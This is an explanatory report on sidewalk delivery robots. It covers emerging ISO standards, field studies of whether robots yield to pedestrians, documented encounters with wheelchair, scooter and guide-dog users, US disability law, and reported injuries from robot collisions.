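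Passing, waiting and priority belong in Part 7, on how robots behave on human pathways. In May 2024, ISO listed Part 7 only as a proposal for a new project. In April, it had recorded the proposal for Part 8, on how robots should communicate with people on sidewalks, as abandoned. The August overview still lists signals between robots and people as a topic, so the subject may have moved elsewhere in the series. Part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance, is further along, and ISO lists it as an approved project with a working draft.

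In 2024, a legislature looking for an international rule on who yields would have found very little to adopt. Work on engineering topics was progressing faster than work on social ones, perhaps because engineers from different countries can agree more easily on what a sensor should detect than on what counts as polite.

### Who writes the standard

Standards committees are unelected, and their members are usually people whose employers can spare them for years of meetings, which favors manufacturers over wheelchair users. ISO also sells its documents, and the 24-page overview costs 135 Swiss francs. If a law required operators to follow a standard sold in the same way, pedestrians would have to pay to read the rules for how robots must behave around them.

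The usual reply is that standards are voluntary until a government adopts them, so elected politicians have the final say. In Japan, for example, parliament decided that robots must yield to pedestrians, and the industry's standard serves only as evidence that a machine is soundly built. A legislature that divided the work this way could leave technical requirements to engineers and still decide who must yield.

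Engineering questions can't always be separated from questions about who should yield. When a robot needs four seconds to decide to reverse, its designer has an engineering problem, but the person waiting may care more about who has to give way. In Korea, the institute that certifies the robots is also meant to promote the robot industry, as its name suggests. Leaving the rules to elected legislatures doesn't by itself prevent industry influence, since American legislatures passed statutes that robot companies had helped write.

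### Local customs and local powers

In Tokyo people stand on the left of an escalator, and in Osaka they traditionally stand on the right. A national rule requiring robots to keep to one side would be easy to test, but it would annoy people in one of those cities. Critics fear that uniform rules will override many such small habits.

Japan's law mostly avoids conflict with local customs because it specifies little. It requires robots to yield, but METI's summary specifies a side only for roads with no sidewalk, where robots keep to the right edge. A rule this general doesn't help robots follow local customs either. As a national standard becomes more detailed, robots become more predictable but also more likely to violate the customs of some towns.

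National rules can leave room for local decisions about where robots go. Japan introduced a supplementary road sign that can apply a restriction to robots alone, or exempt them from one, according to the Ishikawa circular. But Japanese mayors have little formal influence. The circular requires a prefecture's commission to consult the mayor of every municipality on the route before approving a driverless car service. It describes no such step for sidewalk robots, whose operators give the police a week's notice.

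Britain may give local government more control. Hendy (2026), in *Delivery Services*, said that local leaders need control over where robots operate, and pointed to a devolution bill that includes powers to require licences for the machines. The national category would define what a robot is and how it must be built, and councils could refuse a fleet or attach conditions. The arrangement's value depends on whether councils may set stricter terms than the national ones, a power that Georgia largely denies its cities.

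## Do robots give way to pedestrians in practice?

Almost every law on delivery robots requires them to yield. Researchers who have watched the robots on real streets and paths saw few collisions, but people did much of the stepping aside.

### Robots that tell people to move

The most direct evidence comes from Seoul. Cheon and Shin's *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks, much of it spent walking beside delivery robots. Their earlier paper, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), covers the same two weeks, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

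Cheon and Shin worked in two districts, a business center that about 650,000 people commute to or visit each day and a newer, quieter area of offices and apartments on the edge of the city. Each district had two to six robots running at a time, all about 0.7 m (28 inches) tall. The researchers took notes, photographs and videos, and interviewed shop staff, couriers, cleaners and residents. They sorted this material into themes but did not count encounters.

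In both districts, pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed or changed direction while the robot kept its course. If somebody stood in the way, the robot sounded a car-like horn or played a recording of a woman's voice: "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege" and define it as "a tacit, normalized expectation that humans will yield to robots". It is a habit rather than a legal right, and they trace it partly to how engineers designed the robots.

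The robots used these sounds almost exclusively on people. When a dog, a sign, a delivery box or another robot was in the way, they went around it silently. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin conclude that the design assumes that people, unlike other obstacles, will move when told to.

If the robots could have gone around people as they did around objects, they didn't need to sound the horn. But a detour around a person is harder to plan than one around a box, because the person may step into the robot's new path. The robots also didn't always get around objects. One shopkeeper said that when a parked bike blocked a robot, "it just waits until someone moves it".

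Without counts, "typically" could mean 60 percent of encounters or 95 percent. The robots often stopped, especially at lunchtime, so "keeping course" in a crowd often meant stopping, honking and continuing once the way was clear. Company staff followed the robots with phones and controllers and could change their speed or route, so staff may have controlled some of what looked like the robots' own behavior.

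The Korean robots ran under a temporary exemption from traffic rules, and the country's permanent scheme gives certified robots the status of pedestrians without a clear duty to yield. A robot that told people to move was therefore not obviously breaking any rule. The same message would be much harder to defend in Florida, where robots must yield to pedestrians.

### Who stopped and who swerved on an Arizona campus

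The best data come from Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff, where Starship's robots had been delivering food since March 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed ten campus sites over five days in the fall of 2021, collecting 187 hours of usable video. Two researchers separately reviewed each 15-minute clip that showed a robot, looking for moments when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other, and then settled any disagreements. They excluded cases in which someone had deliberately approached the robot.

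The researchers graded each encounter by its post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a student reaches a point on a path 1.2 seconds after a robot clears it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The researchers classed a gap of up to 1.5 seconds as a dangerous conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as a moderate one, and anything longer as a normal interaction.

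The report includes 201 encounters, 192 of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Of those 192, 40 were dangerous conflicts, including 38 with pedestrians, and 66 were moderate conflicts. In 12 cases the gap between the robot and the person was zero, which means either that they collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. The report doesn't count these two outcomes separately.

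"Dangerous" is probably too strong for most of these encounters. Traffic engineers first used the measure for cars, and a 1.5-second gap behind a car at 30 miles per hour is far more alarming than the same gap behind a robot at 4. People crossing a busy plaza often walk through the same spot a second apart. Gehrke and colleagues concede that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

The average traffic at each site implies that robots passed the cameras roughly 3,000 times, so about one passage in 15 led to an encounter and about one in 75 led to a dangerous conflict.

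The records of who took evasive action are more useful for judging right of way. Pedestrians swerved in 105 of their 169 encounters, stopped or slowed in six, sped up in two and did nothing in 56.

The robots came to a full stop in at least 60 of the 201 encounters and swerved in fewer than 20. In about 80 they did nothing, mostly when they had reached the spot first. These are rough estimates, made by subtracting the people's reactions from the combined totals, because the report doesn't list the robots' reactions separately.

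Robots and people adjusted to each other at broadly similar rates, but the robots stopped while the people went around them. Under a collision-based definition of right of way like Kentucky's, a robot that stops has yielded, even though the pedestrian had to go around it. Stepping aside takes almost no effort for a healthy student, but some people can't do it.

Conflicts clustered where paths met and where they were narrow, and 55 of the 169 pedestrian encounters happened at one site with three junctions. The gaps between robot and pedestrian tended to be shorter when the robot reached the spot first and longer when the two approached head-on, probably because a person facing the robot could see it coming and adjust early.

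### Stops that don't work as yielding

For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues watched Kiwibot's robots for 25 hours over 16 sessions during Pittsburgh's 2021 pilot. They took field notes and interviewed eight passers-by, but didn't tally who gave way. They saw no collisions or near collisions, which they attribute to quiet routes and to the robots' "stop-and-wait" strategy, in which a robot stops when somebody gets too close and moves again once the person has gone.

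Conditions were easy in other ways too. The robots weighed 34 pounds, no more than three ran at once, and they did not run in heavy rain or snow. Weinberg and colleagues count about 1,400 simulated deliveries and nine real ones, more than Smart Cities Dive reported.

Robots that stopped and waited still caused some obstruction. In one case, a robot stopped a foot or two from a mother and her four children, who gathered around it for more than a minute and blocked the sidewalk. In another, a robot came close to nobody, but a woman took her two barking dogs into the street to keep them away from it. A cyclist swerved around her, and two people walking behind her slowed down.

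A stop can also confuse people. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one of the 22 short clips they transcribed, a robot halts in front of two groups walking across a hall, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. The groups stop too, unsure whether it is waiting for them. After a few seconds they start to walk around it, one group on each side. Just then the robot moves off into the path of a mother and child, who have to hurry to get past.

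Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", in which people nearby can't tell whether a stopped machine is yielding, stuck or about to go. A person who gives way usually makes it obvious by stepping back or catching the other's eye. The robot in the clip gave no such sign, so its stop delayed everyone and left it unclear who should go first.

In another clip, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. Two customers moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and went around the end of the queue instead, where a third customer also had to give way.

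The robots were floor-cleaning machines in an airport, and Brown and colleagues chose clips that show the problem clearly. They stress that they weren't evaluating the robots. The videos are good evidence of how a robot can stop and still fail to yield, but they don't show how often this happens.

People can't always tell whether a delivery robot is waiting for them to move. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, analyzed 117 TikTok videos of robots from several companies, including Starship, Coco and Kiwibot. In one video, a robot keeps turning back and forth, and the person filming assumes they are in its way and says, "Hold on, let me get out of your way." In three others, drivers backed up or drove off because they thought a waiting robot had detected their car in its path.

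Three researchers coded what people did in the videos. To make way for a robot, people changed their path 20 times and stopped eight times. Two stepped onto a lawn and one onto a driveway. In 59 cases, people slowed down or stopped just to look.

The robots gave way too. They often waited at intersections until the road was clear of vehicles. Eight commenters praised robots as polite for stopping or changing course for someone.

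These figures don't show how often such encounters happen, because the sample favors robots in trouble. Yu and colleagues found the videos by searching for "delivery robot" with the words "lost" and "why", and people seldom post a video of a robot that passes them without incident.

### Why the results differ

In all five sets of observations, people changed course because of robots, and the robots did not routinely move out of people's way. Earlier street studies of delivery robots found much the same. Brown and colleagues review those studies and describe bystanders' "accommodation work", which includes clearing space for robots and adapting to their movements.

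The studies differ on how much friction this causes. There were abrupt stops and near collisions in Seoul's business district, but observers saw none in Pittsburgh. Conditions differed in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Crowding | How familiar people were with the robots | What the robot did when somebody was in the way | How encounters got into the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
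| Cheon and Shin, Seoul | Heavy in one district, light in the other | More than a year of service | Horn or spoken message | Observation through the working day |
| Gehrke and colleagues, Arizona | About 400 pedestrians an hour at an average site | Two and a half years of service | Often stopped; chirped when close | All unplanned encounters within five seconds |
| Weinberg and colleagues, Pittsburgh | Light | Often a first sighting | Stopped and waited | 16 observation sessions |
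| Yu and colleagues, TikTok | Varied | Often a first sighting | Varied by model | Search words that favor trouble |
| Brown and colleagues, airport | From empty to packed within minutes | Mostly one-off encounters | Halted without a clear signal | Clips chosen to illustrate problems |

The robots' software explains part of the gap. The robots in Seoul used a horn or a voice to ask for room, while Kiwibot's robots mostly displayed eyes and a few polite words, and waited. Either company could change this with an update, so these results apply to the products and versions studied, not necessarily to the robots now in Los Angeles or Chicago.

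Crowding also matters. The Seoul study is the best evidence of this because the same robots ran all day. At lunchtime they often stopped and honked. Outside the busy hours they moved smoothly, and a shopkeeper said approvingly that one was "doing well". People in the business district walked fast and watched their phones, so they often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment.

Larco, a researcher on the four American pilot programs that used Kiwibot's robots, told Streetsblog USA that the programs had produced "more curiosity than anything". But he warned that a much larger fleet or a denser area might bring different problems. The lack of trouble in Pittsburgh is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a crowded downtown sidewalk.

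Novelty can bias the results in either direction. People seeing a robot for the first time stop to photograph, help or test it, and six people in the TikTok videos deliberately stepped in front of one. People who meet robots every day behave differently. A cargo driver in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that he moved his cart aside when two robots came past together at lunchtime. A visitor watching the robots pass might not realize he had made room for them.

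Cheon and Shin chose districts where robots had operated for more than a year to reduce the effect of novelty. Their study is therefore a better guide to how people will behave once robots are common, at least where the robots are programmed to ask for room.

### Courtesy or necessity?

A person may step aside for a robot as a courtesy, or because they have no real choice when it is blocking the path or heading straight for them. The two can look identical on video. The courtesy is harmless and often pleasant, but in the second case the robot has failed to yield.

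For most of the 105 swerves in Arizona, the footage shows who changed direction, but not what the robot would have done if the person had walked straight on. Suppose a woman meets a robot head-on and moves half a metre to her left when it is three metres away. She has moved too early for anyone to know whether the robot would have stopped for her or reached her before it reacted. If it would have stopped, she moved out of habit or kindness.

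A lack of collisions doesn't prove that robots yield, because even a robot that never yields can have a good safety record if everyone else yields to it. In an experiment in Delft in the Netherlands, which Weinberg and colleagues summarize, researchers made a remote-controlled robot ignore people. The people had to move out of its way, and they generally adapted well.

People's words and gestures sometimes show which of the two motives they had. One person in the TikTok videos was plainly being courteous, apologizing to a robot for blocking it and waving it through with an "after you" motion. A Pittsburgh construction worker who lifted a tube so that a robot could roll underneath, and smiled as it went by, was also acting freely.

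By contrast, the mother at the airport who pulled her child along was forced to hurry. People who step off a narrow sidewalk onto the grass are probably giving way under pressure too, though a generous person might do the same even when there is enough room to pass.

Stepping aside for the robot's horn in Seoul was closer to necessity, since people were complying with a signal to move even if they didn't mind, and many didn't seem to. According to Cheon and Shin, people who worked on the street all day were not bothered by the robots, and some office workers who called a robot a nuisance on the way to lunch patted it on the way back. This suggests that most people found the burden small, though it doesn't settle who should have priority. The burden falls mainly on people who can't easily move aside, and the field studies observed very few of them.

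The studies are therefore good evidence that people often give way to robots, but weak evidence about why. To find out how often people are forced to give way, researchers would need to know what the robot was about to do when the person moved.

### What the operators know

Operators probably already have logs of the paths their software planned, which would show whether the robot had begun to slow when the person stepped aside. None of the five studies had access to such logs, and no large operator appears to have published figures on how often its robots yield to pedestrians.

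The closest thing to operator data is Weinberg and colleagues' list of 17 incidents over six months in the Pittsburgh pilot, drawn from reports by residents and Kiwibot's own staff. Most of the incidents they describe involved people mistreating the robots. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. In another incident, a robot collided with a seated café customer, although the researchers saw no collisions in their 25 hours of observation.

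Twenty-five hours is too short to catch rare events, and the incident list misses common ones. Residents call the city when a robot hits somebody or a vandal throws it away, but not when they have to walk around one. Cheon and Shin propose that regulators require operators to publish how often humans intervene to help their robots. To check whether robots meet their duty to yield, a city could also ask operators to report from the same logs how often a robot stopped for a pedestrian and how often the pedestrian then had to go around it.

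## What happens when robots meet disabled pedestrians

The evidence about disabled pedestrians comes mainly from interviews and individual encounters, because the field studies observed few people who couldn't step around a robot. Three American encounters are well documented, and something different went wrong in each.

### A robot on a curb ramp in Pittsburgh

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a four-lane street that runs through the University of Pittsburgh. Starship was testing about 25 robots around the campus. Ackerman was behind a crowd, so she was already in the road when she saw a robot sitting on the curb ramp on the far side.

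*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) contains Ackerman's fullest account of finding a delivery robot on a curb ramp as she crossed a street in her wheelchair. She expected the robot to move before she reached the ramp, but it was still there when she arrived, about three inches from the edge, and the walk signal was ending. She drove up the sloping side of the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her chair stuck. In an essay excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (2019), she wrote that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street.

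Starship gave two accounts in one day. It first apologized, blamed a mapping error at that intersection, and said its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). That evening, after watching the robot's video, it sent a new statement with no apology. In that statement, the company said it was glad she had been able "to travel past the robot without stopping", according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019).

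Ackerman replied that getting past the robot didn't mean she hadn't been trapped. A video of her getting past it doesn't show that she could do so safely. The two sides disagree about how serious the incident was, but they agree on where the robot was, and its location was the problem.

Starship changed its map to leave more room at crossings. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots were back under human supervision by Friday of the same week.

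The problem may have occurred at more than one corner. Alisa Grishman, who also uses a wheelchair, described getting stuck behind a Starship robot that idled on a curb ramp for three cycles of the traffic light (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*). The city had required Starship to meet with a local accessibility group before receiving its permit, but that consultation alone didn't prevent the problem.

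Ackerman doubted that the robots had a good place to wait. Waiting behind the curb ramp is better than waiting on it, but on many corners wheelchair users turn there to continue along the sidewalk.

### Why stopping can be the harmful act

Operators treat stopping as the safe response to almost anything. Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* explains that a robot stops completely when an object is in front of it. That makes sense on an open sidewalk, because a stationary robot can't run anyone over and most people can walk around it, but a robot stopped on a curb ramp may leave a wheelchair user with no way around.

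Suppose the ramp is 4 feet wide and the robot is 22 inches wide, like Starship's. A robot in the middle leaves 13 inches on each side, and a robot at the edge leaves 26 inches, but a wheelchair user needs about 36. Going back isn't safe either, because crossing four lanes, or roughly 48 feet, takes 14 seconds at the pace engineers use to time pedestrian signals, and the cross traffic will have a green light before then. She might reach another ramp around the corner, but only by driving in the road.

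A remote supervisor is unlikely to solve this in time. According to Starship Technologies' *What happens when a person who is blind*, the company notifies a remote assistant whenever a robot stops. The assistant would then have only a few seconds to look at the video, understand the problem and drive the robot away. Robots also stop at crossings all day, so this stop would not look unusual.

More cautious software could make things worse. If a robot on a ramp stays still when it detects an approaching wheelchair, it blocks the ramp just when the wheelchair user needs it. The robot needs to clear the ramp, which may mean moving while a person is close by.

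Rental bikes can block ramps too. Bennett and colleagues interviewed a wheelchair user in Seattle, whom they call Lydia. At about 11 one night, she watched a man leave a rental bike on the ramp she needed. To reach the adjacent ramp, she had to go through a part of the street where cars had a green light. A robot has a motor, so its operator can prevent this kind of obstruction in a way that a bike company can't.

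### A guide dog in Mountain View

Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and disability advocate, tested a Starship robot after the city council of Mountain View, California, voted in May 2020 to allow the robots. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, she writes that she and her guide dog, Mylo, overtook a moving robot, continued about 10 feet, stopped and turned around. The robot stopped about a foot from Mylo's nose. He tensed, then sat down. Girma waited for the robot to back up, but it didn't move, so she walked around it.

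Starship's general guidance on blind pedestrians describes much the same behavior. Its robots stop for anything in front of them, whether or not a person has a visible disability. By that standard the robot worked correctly, and it avoided a collision. But it made no allowance for a guide dog, gave no signal that Girma could perceive, and didn't move aside, at least while she waited. She doesn't say how long that was, so a remote assistant might eventually have moved the robot.

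Guide dogs seem to cope well with delivery robots. In a 2018 pilot in Milton Keynes, the British charity Guide Dogs and Starship had dogs meet robots head-on, from behind and at a road crossing. All the dogs reacted calmly and most stopped before the robot reached them, according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies, Guide Dogs pilot project findings announced* (2018). Starship Technologies' *New project explores how Guide Dogs and autonomous delivery robots interact* adds that trainers would probably teach dogs to treat the robots like any other obstacle.

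That pilot, which Starship helped run, answers the worry that dogs will panic. It also points to a different problem, because if the dog and the robot both stop, neither clears the way. One blind woman had heard of guide dog users ending up in such a "stalemate" with Amazon's robots.

She was one of 17 blind and low-vision people whom Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed by video in 2021 for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*. Bhat and Zhao recruited participants through the National Federation of the Blind and asked them about vacuum robots, drones and delivery robots. Only six of the 17 had met a delivery robot on a sidewalk, and five of them had found it confusing and worrying.

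In San Francisco, Thomas, aged 79, heard something between bursts of traffic noise, and then his cane touched a moving box. He was alone and had to work out by touch what it was. Ara, who has low vision, walked into a robot when the sun was in her eyes. She was more afraid of a robot breaking her cane than of being hurt, because she needs the cane to get around.

Although the delivery robots startled people, participants rated them 5.4 out of 7 for safety on average, well above drones at 4.4. This suggests that participants generally didn't find the robots very dangerous, but the rating is based on too few encounters to show much more than that.

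### A collision in West Hollywood

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he came up behind a Serve robot. He filmed it swerving into his path each time he tried to pass. When he sped up to get around it, the robot stopped in front of him and he hit it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* reports that his scooter malfunctioned afterwards.

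Serve found that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed somebody very close and made a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney also said that the robot "backed into me", according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*.

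Serve's statement doesn't explain why the prediction was wrong. Chaney and the robot may have kept moving the same way, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. If Chaney was behind the robot on the right, the software could have forecast that he would pass on the right and moved the robot left, blocking him as he steered left to overtake. When he switched to the right, the software could have responded to his earlier move left by moving the robot right, blocking him again. People on foot usually end this by stopping or laughing, but a scooter can't sidestep. The data used to train such software also contains few examples of mobility aids.

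A legal duty to yield would have done little to help Chaney, because the robot was already trying to yield. Serve lacked a reliable way to predict the scooter's path and a gentler fallback than stopping abruptly in front of it.

The video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision for money, and he received death threats. Ackerman also faced abuse for "whining" and said she no longer felt safe on her own campus. After seeing this, some other disabled people will probably decide that reporting a robot isn't worth it, so complaint counts likely understate the problem.

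### What wheelchair users told roboticists

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly about Seattle and Pittsburgh, including disabled residents, activists, city officials, company employees and the workers who charge and repair rental scooters. Most of the material concerns shared bikes and scooters. The main evidence about robots is Ackerman's own story, and the paper doesn't independently confirm it because she is a co-author. The study is more useful on how companies work, since it found that employees knew badly parked vehicles burdened disabled people but saw their job as making the vehicles function.

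In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) focus on sidewalk robots. They interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, and then eight roboticists from companies and universities. Finally, they held four online workshops, each pairing one disabled person with one roboticist to design a robot together.

All 15 participants worried about losing sidewalk space and curb ramps. Several expected to have to back up or leave the sidewalk to let a robot by, and one pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots together. Three saw a problem with robots that stop to let people pass, because the robot may stop where the wheelchair is heading, and changing direction in a manual chair takes effort and precise steering.

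Han and colleagues showed participants videos and pictures, so these are mostly expectations rather than reports of what robots did. But they match what happened to Ackerman, Grishman and Tomko. (Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at Pitt, had been unable to pass a robot in the middle of a sidewalk on the day of Ackerman's encounter.)

The roboticists explained why companies neglect accessibility. An engineer at a large company said that her employer ranked features by impact and effort. If impact means the number of people affected, work for wheelchair users ranks lower. A product manager said that many startups would run out of money if they did the compliance work properly. Both groups wanted disabled people involved from the start, since changes become expensive once the hardware exists.

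### The rules they propose

The interviews and encounters led to fairly concrete proposals. The last column of the table is a judgment about which known encounter each rule would have changed.

| Proposed rule | Where it comes from | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait on a curb ramp | Ackerman's complaint; Starship's stated practice | Ackerman's and Grishman's encounters |
| Replan when a person approaches a curb ramp | A roboticist in Han and colleagues | The same two, if the robot had cleared the ramp |
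| Keep a set distance from people | A roboticist in Han and colleagues | Girma's, where the robot stopped a foot from her dog |
| Announce turns, changes of speed and approaches | Nine of the 15 disabled participants in Han and colleagues | Chaney's, if the robot had announced its swerves in time |
| Make a distinctive sound | All 17 participants in Bhat and Zhao | Thomas's in San Francisco, but not Girma's |
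| Leave the sidewalk on a spoken or button command | Several disabled participants in Han and colleagues | Tomko's, if she could have given the command |
| Limit the number of robots on one street | A roboticist in Han and colleagues | None of these, but it would reduce crowding |

The proposal to keep a distance doesn't specify how far, and a rule for narrow places needs a specific distance. The obvious choice is the US Access Board's figure of 4 feet, measured beside the robot, but operators would then have to keep their robots off the many sidewalks too narrow to leave that much room.

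Some of the proposals conflict. A distinctive sound helps most blind people, but many robots making sounds at once could mask the traffic and footsteps they also listen to when navigating. One of Bhat and Zhao's participants is painfully sensitive to noise. Wheelchair users in the other study liked spoken commands and announcements, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that these might work poorly for blind people. Size also involves a trade-off, since a large robot takes up more of the sidewalk, while a small one is easier to miss and has buttons that are harder to reach.

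The command to leave the sidewalk is the boldest idea and the hardest to carry out. The robot needs somewhere to go, and Florida, for example, lets robots enter the roadway only at crosswalks. Pranksters would also press the button. A command to back up to the last wide place would be more practical, and it would have given Girma what she was waiting for.

Reena, a blind woman in Bhat and Zhao's study, wanted to know whether she should wait for a robot as she would for a car. She said that if she had to behave differently around robots, the etiquette should become "standardized common knowledge". Her request supports the case for uniform national signals.

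### What disability law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 puts separate duties on governments and businesses. State and local governments may not exclude disabled people from their services. In *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this rule covers a city's sidewalks. Federal regulations also require governments to keep accessible features such as curb ramps usable. The regulations allow isolated or temporary interruptions for maintenance or repairs, which don't include a robot blocking a ramp while it waits for a walk signal.

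In *Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014), the same court let a disabled man's ADA claim against the city proceed after he fell while going around a vendor's display that blocked a curb ramp during a car show. A city that licenses robots and knows that they block ramps might face a similar claim. It could reply that a robot, unlike the display, usually moves on by itself. If the city's permit forbids robots to wait on ramps, it could also cite that rule. Under the federal regulations, licensing a company also doesn't make the company's activities the city's own.

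It is uncertain how a court would weigh those points for a moving robot. Han and colleagues suggest only that a robot that blocks access could violate US accessibility mandates. Chaney has said that suing was not his reason for posting his video.

The robot operator's duty to passers-by is less clear than the city's. The ADA's rules for businesses cover listed kinds of places open to the public, such as restaurants and shops, and it isn't clear that a robot operator runs one. The operator doesn't control the sidewalk either. Its firmest obligations may come from permits, such as the Los Angeles rule against reducing the clearance the ADA requires, and from negligence law.

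Disabled customers may have a stronger claim than disabled pedestrians. Girma found that Starship's app didn't work with VoiceOver, the iPhone's built-in screen reader, so she couldn't order. She notes that advocates have already applied the ADA to Netflix's streaming and Domino's online ordering.

Bennett and colleagues also argue that state laws that classify robots as pedestrians give the machines rights under the ADA, including a right to sue property owners over bad sidewalks. This is doubtful, because the ADA protects people with disabilities, and a state traffic code can't extend that protection to machines.

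Before Pennsylvania passed its 2020 law, state representative Sara Innamorato raised Ackerman's case at a hearing. She was told that the state hoped municipalities would ask operators for plans to keep accessible areas clear. But the law doesn't let municipalities write general rules about how robots behave at a ramp.

### Why some disabled people want the robots

All 15 people with mobility disabilities in Han and colleagues' study worried about sharing the sidewalk with delivery robots, but 12 were interested in using them. These views are compatible because someone who finds a trip to the shop exhausting or impossible in snow would benefit more from delivery than most customers, but would also have more trouble getting around a robot that blocks a ramp.

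A robot can also spare people an awkward dependence on others. In one workshop, Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair, wanted a robot to fetch groceries from high shelves. The roboticist admitted that it would be much slower than a human helper, but Adrianne didn't mind if it took three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people. John, who has low vision and had used delivery robots four times, liked not having to tip or feel sorry for a courier in the rain.

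John was one of only two delivery robot customers among Bhat and Zhao's participants. Their satisfaction scores, which work out to a 7 and a 4 out of 7, averaged 5.5. The other, Ara, had paced around her building, which has several entrances, because she didn't know where the robot would stop. It arrived silently. She thought she would have struggled more with no vision at all.

Starship has created fixed pick-up points for visually impaired customers, which should make the robot easier to find but don't help people who can't get outside. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* (2024) reports that customers with mobility disabilities typically need deliveries brought to the doorstep or even set on the kitchen counter. The robots can't climb stairs or take an elevator. Tomko would have liked the convenience, but the robot's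 compartment was several feet below her reach.

So the people who most need delivery may benefit least from delivery robots. None of the pairs in the four workshops designed a food delivery robot. They came up with Adrianne's grocery fetcher, a cargo carrier that follows its user, a crosswalk guide that warns drivers, and a sidewalk snowplow. The snowplow would take up more room than a delivery robot, but it would work when few people are out and leave the path easier to use.

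How much delivery robots help disabled customers also depends on what happens to human couriers. If restaurants keep their couriers, robots give customers who can meet them at the curb another option and nobody loses a service, but if restaurants drop couriers because robots are cheaper, customers who need the bag carried upstairs are worse off. A city could guard against that by requiring operators to offer delivery by a person, at the same price, to anyone who can't collect from a robot.

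## How much injury and obstruction robots cause

No US agency publishes a count of the people delivery robots have injured. The public record is scattered across police reports, lawsuits, local news and company statements. It includes a few serious injuries and many more complaints about blocked sidewalks.

### Known injuries

The best-documented collision happened on September 22, 2023, at an Arizona State University parking garage in Tempe. Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, waited for a Starship robot to pass her on the sidewalk and then walked behind it. The robot reversed into her and knocked her onto her back. The campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), recorded a fresh cut about four inches long on her arm and trouble walking. A colleague of Van Buhler's who reviewed two videos found that the robot drove several feet away, reversed towards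 her again while she lay on the ground, and stopped just short of her.

The video leaves little doubt about the collision, but the cause and the full extent of her injuries are still only alleged. Perez has sued Starship, and KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she claims a spinal fracture. She accuses the company of negligence, using a defective product and failing to yield to a pedestrian, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). She also alleges that an unnamed remote operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. According to Futurism, Starship told reporters in 2024 that it couldn't comment on why the robot had changed direction.

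One detail in the police report may help explain the collision. Shortly before it, the robot had sensibly backed up as a car tried to enter the garage. But when the robot hit Perez, Van Buhler could see nothing in front of it. Backing up to clear the way for one person can put the robot in the path of another, who has no reason to expect it. A rule that made robots back up for wheelchair users would therefore also need to require good rear sensing.

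On October 22, 2025, Conor Shannon was cycling home in Jersey City when he and an Avride robot collided in a bike lane. He flew over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). Shannon alleges that the robot darted into the lane. A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that it pulled into the street directly in front of him. Avride has acknowledged the incident but declined to discuss it.

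Ahern's account of the aftermath is less dramatic than "flee" suggests. She said the robot tried to turn and finish its delivery, so she blocked it with her leg and took photographs. Shannon planned to sue Avride and Uber, whose app the robot was delivering for. His lawyer hadn't filed suit by mid-May 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether he has since.

People can also get hurt by tripping over a robot. In the fall of 2025, a 33-year-old man in Chicago tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. He is probably Anthony Jonas, who stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it easier to see, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*.

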